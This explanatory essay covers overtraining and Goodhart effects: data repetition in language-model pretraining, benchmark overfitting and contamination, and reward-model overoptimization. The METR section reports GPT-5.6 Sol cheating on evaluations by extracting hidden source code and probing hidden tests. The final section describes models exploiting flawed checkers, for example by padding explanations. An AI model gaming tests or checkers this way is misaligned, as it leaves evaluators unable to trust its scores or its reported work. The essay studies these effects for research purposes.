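Language models now provide some of the best evidence on long training, because developers are running short of new text. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), with the same kind of loss as the image classifier. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers traditionally showed the model most of the text only once. Now they have to decide how often to repeat it.

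Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues gave an influential answer in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which found that repetition helps, with diminishing returns. They fitted a formula that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text. For U unique tokens and R repetitions after the first pass, the equivalent amount is:

U × (1 + R* × (1 − exp(−R/R*)))

R* is a constant fitted to the experiments. If R* is 15, for example, four passes over the same text are equivalent to about 3.7 passes' worth of new text, and no number of passes can be equivalent to more than 16 passes' worth.

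This formula can describe a plateau but not a decline in performance, because the equivalent amount of text never falls as R increases. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens and found that repetition first lowered the loss on new text, then raised it. They also note that Muennighoff and colleagues knew of the discrepancy and, before fitting their formula, removed most of the runs that overfit, so the plateau was partly a result of which runs remained. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports the same failure of this type of formula, both for general text and for the smaller collections that developers use to specialize a model.

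Kim and colleagues also found that a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million, even when they retuned the number of passes through the data for each size. When they also tuned weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to as much as 30 times its usual strength, the loss fell steadily with size. The harm from adding parameters thus depended on the training method, as theory for regression with well-tuned regularization would predict.

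Several experiments have since measured where the loss is lowest. Yang and colleagues trained on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text and found the minimum after roughly 9 to 14 passes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens for 100 passes. The loss reached a minimum of 4.015 at pass 16, then rose continuously and ended well above its level after one pass. Randomly replacing 15% of the input tokens during training lowered the minimum to 3.841 and delayed it to pass 28. Chen and colleagues tried many such changes, but the loss eventually rose in every run.

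Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, replaced the plateau formula with one that allows for harm. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. For a model with N parameters, the simplest version of their formula is:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The next two terms shrink as the model and the total amount of training text grow. The last term is a penalty for repetition, which is larger for bigger models and smaller collections of text. A, B, P and the exponents are fitted constants. The formula fitted their own results much better than the older one did. It also did better on the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues published, including runs of up to 64 passes.

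If P is positive, the formula implies that enough repetition is worse than a single pass. Extra passes can lower the third term by at most B/U^β, its value after one pass, while the last term grows without limit. But the size of P depends on training choices. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay reduced it by about 70%.

They also tested the formula by using it to choose a model size and number of passes for 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computing power. It gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes, while a formula that treats repeated text as new gave 700 million parameters and 10 passes. The larger model did better in this comparison because it took fewer passes. Its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on new text was 17.73, compared with 20.44 for the smaller model. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*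 (2026) likewise treats the penalty as growing with passes and model size, and shrinking with the amount of data.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often repeating training data increases loss. Chai and Xiong trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes, and compared repeated runs with runs that made one pass over the same text. About a quarter of the repeated runs with such a comparison ended with a higher loss than the single pass. Nearly all of these made many passes over little unique text per parameter.

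In less extreme conditions, repetition was useful. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as a new one. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after four or five passes when total training was at most 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. For a fixed collection of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Repeating each chunk of text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading out the same number of repetitions.

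All of these rises in loss count as declines from peak performance. Whether some of them are also net harm depends on the baseline. Compared with the model after its first pass, the additional passes did net harm in about a quarter of Chai and Xiong's comparisons and in Chen and colleagues' long training run. Net harm compared with the untrained network would require a much higher loss. A model that gave the same probability to each of 150,000 possible tokens, about the size of the vocabulary that Chen and colleagues used, would have a loss of about 11.9. A rise from 4.0 to somewhat above the one-pass level therefore does not show that training was worse than no training.

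The experiments provide less evidence about accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested their models on five sets of questions, but only at the points where the loss was lowest, so they did not check whether accuracy fell after pass 16. At those points, the model with the lowest loss had only the second-highest average accuracy. A higher loss doesn't necessarily mean that a model answers fewer questions correctly, though it can still be harmful in itself, because a language model usually generates text by sampling from its probabilities.

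The effect of repeating training data also depends on the stage of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repeating a smaller set of examples can work better than using a larger set when developers fine-tune a model on long chains of reasoning. A limit on repetition measured in pretraining may therefore not apply to later training on a narrower task.

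### Longer pretraining and later fine-tuning

More training can also hurt performance when the model isn't overfitting its training text. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. The goal is then a good fine-tuned model, and the quality of the pretrained model is a proxy for that.

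Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested this proxy on OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters whose developers had published versions from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on a set of conversations, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on science questions. It did about as well as a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

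By the grades used here, this result is a modest decline from the peak. It is not close to net harm, because the fine-tuned model was still as good as one with half the pretraining. Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in models with 7 billion parameters, at least up to 3 trillion tokens. The published versions also came from a single pretraining run in which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) fell over time, so they differed in learning rate as well as in number of tokens.

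To remove this problem, they trained small models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and reduced the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the parameters or fine-tuned the models on other tasks. The same amount of noise, or fine-tuning with the same learning rate, did more damage to models with longer pretraining. At first, the benefits of pretraining outweighed this growing fragility, but in many of the experiments, more pretraining eventually left the model worse after the noise or fine-tuning.

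A simple network with two linear layers shows how this can happen. The network learns the features of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s². But if someone later adds random noise to the parameters, the feature also gives that noise another way to affect the output, which costs 2dγ²s, where d is the size of each layer and γ² is the variance of the noise. The net change in the loss after adding noise is therefore:

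(2dγ² − s) × s

If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the final loss by 3, learning one of strength 1 lowers it by 0.5, and learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Every feature improves the model before noise is applied, but the weak ones make it worse after noise is applied. Without noise, longer training would always help.

Later studies suggest that the decline depends on how developers carry out both stages. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes it to lowering the learning rate during pretraining, which makes the loss more sensitive to small changes in the model's parameters. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), overtraining did less damage when developers moved gradually from the pretraining task to the new one, or kept mixing in some of the original text. *Reusing Overtrained Language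 Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) describes a milder problem, closer to a plateau than a decline, in which a second stage of pretraining still helps overtrained models, but helps less the more they were overtrained.

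## What happens when the test set becomes the target?

Researchers could see the declines in the previous section because they had held back some data for testing. But a test set can become a target too. Researchers have used the same few public test sets in thousands of papers, keeping only the changes that raised the score. In what is called adaptive overfitting, they select models over the years that suit those particular test images, even though they don't train on them. Here M is the score on the shared test set, and G is performance on new data from the same source.

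The earlier guarantee for choosing among finished classifiers assumes that researchers design all of them before testing any. In that case, *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) argues there is little cause for concern, because test sets usually hold at least ten thousand examples. In practice, researchers see each model's score before designing the next, and each score reveals a little about the test labels.

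### Working out the answers from the scores

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how someone can get a high score in a Kaggle competition without learning anything about the task. Kaggle is a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Participants submit predicted labels, and a public leaderboard shows how well they do on part of the test set.

Suppose a leaderboard uses 4,000 examples with two equally common labels. A participant submits 1,000 lists of random labels, keeps the 500 or so that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each example. The lists kept average only about 0.6 percentage points better than chance, but the vote combines these small advantages and scores about 61%. On any other examples, it is right half the time. The best single list would have scored only about 52.6%. With k submissions and n examples, the inflation from voting grows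 roughly as √(k/n), while the inflation from picking the best of k fixed lists grows only as √((ln k)/n).

An analyst can make the same mistake by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and 10,000 attributes unrelated to the label. The analyst keeps the attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, picks the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and classifies by their majority vote. The classifier scores over 63% on the test set, although its true accuracy is 50%, because the same test set was used to choose the attributes. The mistake is easy to miss because checking every attribute against the test set looks careful.

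In both simulations, the score becomes useless as a measure of the classifier's true accuracy, but that accuracy stays at 50%, no worse than a coin flip.

Both papers also propose ways to reuse a test set by revealing less about it. Dwork and colleagues' method compares a classifier's training and test scores. It returns the training score if the two are close, and otherwise returns the test score with random noise added. In their simulation, the estimates were accurate to within about four points. When they made 20 of the attributes useful, the analyst still found a good classifier.

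Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, shows a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. With a margin of one percentage point, the displayed score can improve only about 100 times. This limits the feedback a participant can receive, and therefore the number of classifiers it can lead to, so Hoeffding's inequality can bound the error for all of them. The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 examples, even the best margin allows an error of about 22 percentage points. In simulated attacks, however, scores rose only slightly above their true values on the Ladder, but far above them on the ordinary leaderboard.

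### New test data for old models

Most researchers aren't trying to attack a test set, so these simulations may exaggerate the problem. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They drew images from the same sources as the original test sets, followed the original labeling process, and tested classifiers from about a decade of research.

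In the same year, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al.) studied 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, used for leaderboard scores during the competition, and a private part, whose scores it reveals only after the competition ends. If participants have overfit the public part, their private scores should be lower than their public scores.

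| | Did scores fall? | Did rankings hold? | Did better old scores mean better new ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 new images | Yes, by 3 to 15 points | Almost entirely | Yes, about 1.7 new points per old point |
| ImageNet, 10,000 new images | Yes, by 11 to 14 points | Almost entirely | Yes, about 1.1 new points per old point |
| Kaggle, private test data | Little, typically under 1 point among top entries | Not analyzed | Yes, about one for one in nearly all competitions scored by accuracy |

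Adaptive overfitting doesn't seem to explain the drops on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers had more time to fit later models to the old test images, so it should have hurt those models most. But on CIFAR-10, the best classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method's fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder than the originals. For ImageNet, they asked paid workers which photographs matched each category. When they used only the images that workers chose most often, average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test set. When they used images that workers chose about as often as the original ones, average accuracy was about 12 points lower than on the original test set. The labels were correct in both cases, so a small change in how people select images can account for a drop of this size.

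The extra gain per point is weaker evidence than it seems, because a harder test spreads out models that had crowded near the top of an easier one. Recht and colleagues' model of image difficulty accounts for this by converting each accuracy into standard deviations of a normal distribution. On that scale, the best CIFAR-10 classifier leads the older method by 1.08 standard deviations on both test sets, so progress on the old images carried over in full but didn't grow. They also note that they can't rule out that reusing the old test set inflated every model's score equally, which wouldn't have changed the rankings.

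The Kaggle study mostly avoids this problem, because in most competitions both parts of the test set come from the same population. Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had unusually large average gaps. One of these had a split that was not properly random. Of the other four, one had a test set drawn from only seven people, and the rest had very small test sets. Roelofs and colleagues found traces of overfitting elsewhere. Gaps too large to be due to chance were more common among the top submissions than among each team's first submission, though the gaps were usually small.

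They did not analyze changes in rank, because submissions with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites their study as showing that public scores predict private rankings remarkably well, which is more than their analysis showed.

There are two main explanations for why so much reuse did so little damage. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who check only whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are in effect using the Ladder. Recht and colleagues add that researchers may test only a narrow range of models. Many of the networks they tested made the same mistakes on CIFAR-10, and shared errors make it less likely that one model will win by luck. Their data don't support one explanation over the other.

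An automated search that selects training settings, such as network size, by validation score can sometimes lower G. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that about 40% of searches moved from one setting to another that did worse on separate test data. These are declines from the peak, though noise in the test scores probably makes them look more common than they are.

### Test questions in the training data

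Language models can also learn test answers directly, because developers train them on web text that often includes benchmark questions and their solutions. This contamination amounts to training on part of the test set, whether or not anyone intended it.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) measured the effect by writing new problems in the style of GSM8k, a popular arithmetic benchmark. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's own problems, which suggests that contamination was partly responsible. The leading models showed little or no drop, and even the worst-affected model families showed strong signs that they could reason about new problems.

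New questions don't help if developers can choose which scores to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users enter a prompt and vote between answers from two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised the rating by about 100 points, a lead that corresponds to winning about 64% of votes. Part of such a gain is luck, but when the versions differ in quality, part may come from answers that voters really prefer.

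Private testing also gives companies more of the Arena's data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They conclude that these practices lead to overfitting to the Arena instead of better models in general. But their experiment shows only that Arena data helps on Arena-style prompts. Performance on other tasks could still improve, worsen or stay the same. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

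### Two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and changes the code to solve it. The change passes if it satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision.

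One reason was that some of the problems were faulty. Software engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not consistently solved, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

The other reason was contamination. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or the exact problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a detail from the project's release notes that the tests required but the task description did not. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, while the best score had risen by only 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. At that level, a higher score could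 easily come from better recall. OpenAI concluded that gains no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real-world software development, though it considered the benchmark a strong signal of progress when it was new.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. A review assisted by AI agents found 27.4% of the tasks broken, while human engineers found 34.1%. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

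Since the best model failed only 19.7% of the tasks, the broken tasks it passed must make up at least 7.7% of the total, even by the lower count. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete fixes, but the same review put only 4.1% of tasks in that group. To pass the other broken tasks, the model may have inferred the missing requirements or remembered the original code. Broken tests can therefore make a score too high or too low, and we can't tell from the total which effect is larger.

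### When the model cheats

METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, ran into a different problem in June, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

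If METR counts cheating as failure, as it normally does, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts cheating as success, the estimate is over 270 hours. If it discards those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure would put the model about level with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos.

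METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

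This case is closer to Goodhart's original idea than the image benchmarks are, because the system under test responds to the measure. Nobody had to select among many models to make the score unreliable.

### A useless score doesn't mean a lack of ability

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, believe on mathematical grounds that artificial general intelligence is impossible. They separately argue that contaminated and gamed benchmarks undermine the empirical case against this view. They point out that leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro at its release, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, though they grant that Pro has harder tasks. But the best score on Pro reached 80.3% within eight months. The broken tasks make it hard to tell how much of that rise reflects ability, but the low first score still isn't good evidence of a lasting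 inability.

A benchmark can stop measuring an ability even as models keep getting better at it. Suppose three successive models can fix 50%, 60% and 70% of new software bugs, but contamination and broken tests give all three a benchmark score of about 80%. Researchers then need another measure, such as newly written problems, to see that each model is better than the last.

SWE-bench Verified at its highest scores and METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol have both lost most of their value as measures. Neither shows that ability plateaued, because neither evaluation tracked ability separately from the score. In the simulations, performance on the true goal stayed flat, but only because there was nothing to learn. There was no plateau on CIFAR-10, on ImageNet or in most of the Kaggle competitions, where better scores still meant better performance on new data.

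None of these benchmark cases shows net harm, and on ImageNet accuracy improved substantially. The best classifier correctly classified 72.2% of the new images, compared with 44.0% for AlexNet, a network from 2012.

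## What happens when a language model is trained hard against a reward model?

When developers train a language model hard against a reward model, the reward model's score keeps rising, while the quality it is meant to measure usually rises at first and then levels off or falls. Most measurements show a decline from the peak. A few recent ones show net harm, which none of the benchmark cases showed.

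Developers use reward models because people can't judge every answer a language model gives during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model learns from a limited set of human comparisons between pairs of answers, and a training program then adjusts the language model to give answers that score highly. Here, M is the reward model's score, and G is how good people would find the answers.

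### A large model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton wanted to measure G at many levels of optimization pressure, but collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

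They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt, with n up to 60,000 in their experiments, and the experimenters keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. They mostly ran it without the usual KL penalty, which in their tests affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early.

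They measured optimization pressure with KL divergence. Each answer from the optimized model has one probability under that model and another under the starting model. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, averaged over many answers. If a typical answer has become 20 times as likely, the KL divergence is about 3.

Best-of-n has an exact formula. An answer whose score beats a share u of all answers is n × u^(n−1) times as likely to be the best of n as to be a single random answer. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winners gives:

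KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 0.2 for the best of two, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000.

### Where the curves peak and where they return to zero

Gao, Schulman and Hilton shifted the gold scores so that the starting model averages zero, which means that a negative average would be net harm. With d = √KL, and with α and β as constants fitted to each proxy, the gold scores followed two simple curves:

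| | Best of n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β ln d |
| d at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| d at the return to zero | α/β | exp(α/β) |
| KL at the return ÷ KL at the peak | 4 | e², or about 7.4 |

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" bases its best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then tests it up to n = 60,000, so the formula successfully predicted results that weren't used to choose it. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

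Both curves fall slowly just after their peaks. At twice the KL divergence of the peak, the model has lost about 17% of its peak gain with best-of-n and about 8% with reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning's higher ratio (7.4, against 4 for best-of-n) doesn't mean it is safer, because it used far more KL to get the same change in score. Its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. On the fitted curve, a model therefore returns to its starting score after only e (about 2.7) times as many steps as it took to reach the peak. With best-of-n, if the gold score peaks at the best of 100, returning to the starting score takes four times the KL, which means choosing from about 5 million answers per prompt. Even choosing from 60,000 answers would bring the score back to its starting point only if it had peaked by about the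 best of 32.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton report that scores rose and then fell, but they don't report any run returning to its starting score. Their measurements are therefore evidence of decline, and further training would do net harm only if their curves continue to hold at higher KL divergence.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxies gave better results. Under reinforcement learning, α was about the same for proxies of every size, while β shrank smoothly as they grew. A small change in β can have a large effect because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β. In an invented example where α is 0.5, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.15 moves the peak from a KL of 20 to 106 and raises the gold score there from 0.90 to 1.55.

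The number of comparisons used to train the proxy also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size predicted preferences little better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Larger proxies needed nearly as many comparisons to pass this threshold but improved faster beyond it. Training a proxy on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't change the gold score, whereas training it on 8,000 different comparisons raised the score substantially.

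Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. This score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

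They derive this from a model in which gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With C comparisons, the gain over the starting model is at most:

σ × √(2 × min(KL, ln(1 + 2pC)))

Here p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because C comparisons involve at most 2C answers and give no information about any others. At best, they can be used to pick the best relevant answer among those 2C, and the largest of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by about 37%.

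The experiments don't establish the exact form. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peaks and the plain logarithm for 99.0%, though the square root did clearly better for the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues also stopped at 8,192 answers, so if a proxy's gold score was still rising at that point, its "peak" would be where the search stopped.

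Their theory predicts that the gold score will plateau rather than decline. In the theory, the best proxy gives each answer its expected gold score given the comparisons. Raising the expected proxy score then raises the expected gold score by the same amount, so more optimization may stop helping but can't hurt. The gold score can decline only if the reward model is worse than this best proxy.

When Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared their 1.2-billion-parameter language model with one of 6 billion, size had little effect on overoptimization. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The researchers had thought a larger model might exploit the proxy's errors sooner. They tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

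### Why normal noise can't explain the decline

If G is normal and M is G plus independent normal noise, the average G at a given M rises linearly with M, as shown earlier. Gao, Schulman and Hilton use this to rule out such noise, the simplest explanation of their results, because it would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Small, bounded errors would have nearly the same effect. Since the gold score did fall, either the noise has some other distribution or the decline has another cause.

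They think the main cause is extremal Goodhart. As training continues, the model's answers become less like those the proxy learned from, and the proxy's scores become less reliable. They interpret β as a measure of this failure and α as the effect of ordinary selection for noise, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score from the beginning.

The decline doesn't show whether the reward model's errors are independent of the goal, because independent heavy-tailed errors can also lower the goal from its peak. A best-of-n run that ended below zero would be more informative, because selecting from a pool can't cause net harm if the errors are independent. So if they are independent, the fitted best-of-n curve must stop holding before it crosses zero.

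### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from a formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength λ:

probability after training ∝ starting probability × exp(reward/λ)

This relationship also works in reverse, so a language model's probabilities imply a reward for each answer. If training has made one answer more likely and another less likely, the first has the higher implied reward. DPO adjusts the model until these rewards match people's choices.

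Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of λ. To measure quality, they had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

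The models' win rate rose and then fell as their KL divergence from the starting model increased. Runs that moved far from the starting model often peaked after a quarter of the data and then declined, before any example was repeated. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. How accurately a model's implied ratings predicted the preferred answer was only weakly related to the quality of its summaries.

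The reinforcement-learning curve from 2022 fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but don't show which formula describes the pattern. The two formulas give different predictions of how soon the model would return to its starting quality.

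Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that nobody compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The starting model gives A and B equal probability, and the data contain only two comparisons, one preferring A to B and one preferring B to A. The DPO loss is then as low as possible whenever the trained model also gives A and B equal probability. It could give them 50% each, or 0.5% each and put the other 99% on C, which isn't in the data. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to answers outside their training data.

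### When a program checks the answers

Reinforcement learning now often uses an automatic checker instead of a model of human preferences. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. Outside mathematics and code, the checker is usually imperfect, and training can reinforce bad outputs that it wrongly accepts.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a condition for when this does harm. The paper considers a checker that accepts every right answer and also some wrong ones. If the checker accepts a share p of the model's answers, and a share h of those are wrong, the model is right p(1 − h) of the time. If p is 50% and h is 10%, 45% of answers are right. If training raises p to 80% and h to 30%, 56% are right, so the model has improved even though it exploits the checker more. If p then rises to 90% and h to 55%, only about 40% are right, so G has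 fallen below its starting value even though M has risen throughout.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures this exactly by using a task in which a computer can calculate the true score of every answer. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The language model has to explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out which features caused the decision in each one. The true score is high if the model cites those features and few others.

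They trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against the exact score and against several flawed checkers. Before this training, its true score was 0.731 on rules it had not seen:

| What the checker rewarded | Checker's final score | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| The exact true score | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Citing enough features to determine the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Citing the features that matter, with no penalty for extras | 0.974 | 0.692 |
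| Stating the right decision, whatever the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The model exploited the checkers in the second and third rows by padding its explanations. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. The checker in the second row did net harm, since the true score ended 0.064 below where it started. The other two drops, of 0.039 and 0.017, are inconclusive because each score has an uncertainty of about 0.02, which makes the uncertainty in the difference between two scores about 0.03.

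The replications support a weaker claim than net harm, because Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the shortfall from a model trained on the exact score, not from the starting model. By that definition, the checker in the second row did damage in all ten replication runs, clearly in seven, but the amount varied widely.

Before training, the checker that rewards only the right decision preferred the worse of two explanations about half the time, no better than chance, compared with about a fifth of the time for the checker in the second row. Yet it did less harm. Almost every explanation stated the right decision and so got the same score, which left the model with nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps. A checker that is often right can therefore do more harm than a useless one if its mistakes reward something the model can easily do more of.

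This limits what the 2022 curves can predict. The proxies in that study all learned from the same gold model and differed mainly in size and amount of data, so it makes sense that a few smoothly varying constants described them. Hand-written checkers, by contrast, differ in what they miss. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also warned that their curves might break down once models could deliberately manipulate a proxy. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code, which suggests that current models can at least find ways around a checker.

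*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) reports a much larger loss, but it partly reflects how they scored missing answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, whether or not it was right. Accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, almost entirely because the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and the responses had grown to the 256-token limit, so many were probably cut off before they gave an answer.

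Sahoo and Shenk also used a second score, which adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for none. Their figures imply that this score fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03 per question. The model stopped giving wrong answers as well as right ones. Whether that is a disaster depends on whether G scores a missing answer as low as a wrong one.

### Who judges the result?

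The main weakness of the 2022 experiment is that its gold standard is itself a model. One prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages passing vehicles, and the gold model scored it higher, at 0.55, although most people would surely prefer "A sponge".

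The proxies learn the gold model's mistakes from its labels, and an experiment that measures success by the gold score can't detect those mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real use. For example, if the gold model and a proxy both overrate long descriptions, human approval could fall while both scores rise.

Human evidence supports the direction of the effect more than its size. Gao, Schulman and Hilton write that researchers had often seen quality fall under too much optimization, but had not measured it carefully because human comparisons are expensive. Rafailov and colleagues also point to user studies and controlled experiments. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual training of the language model to future work.

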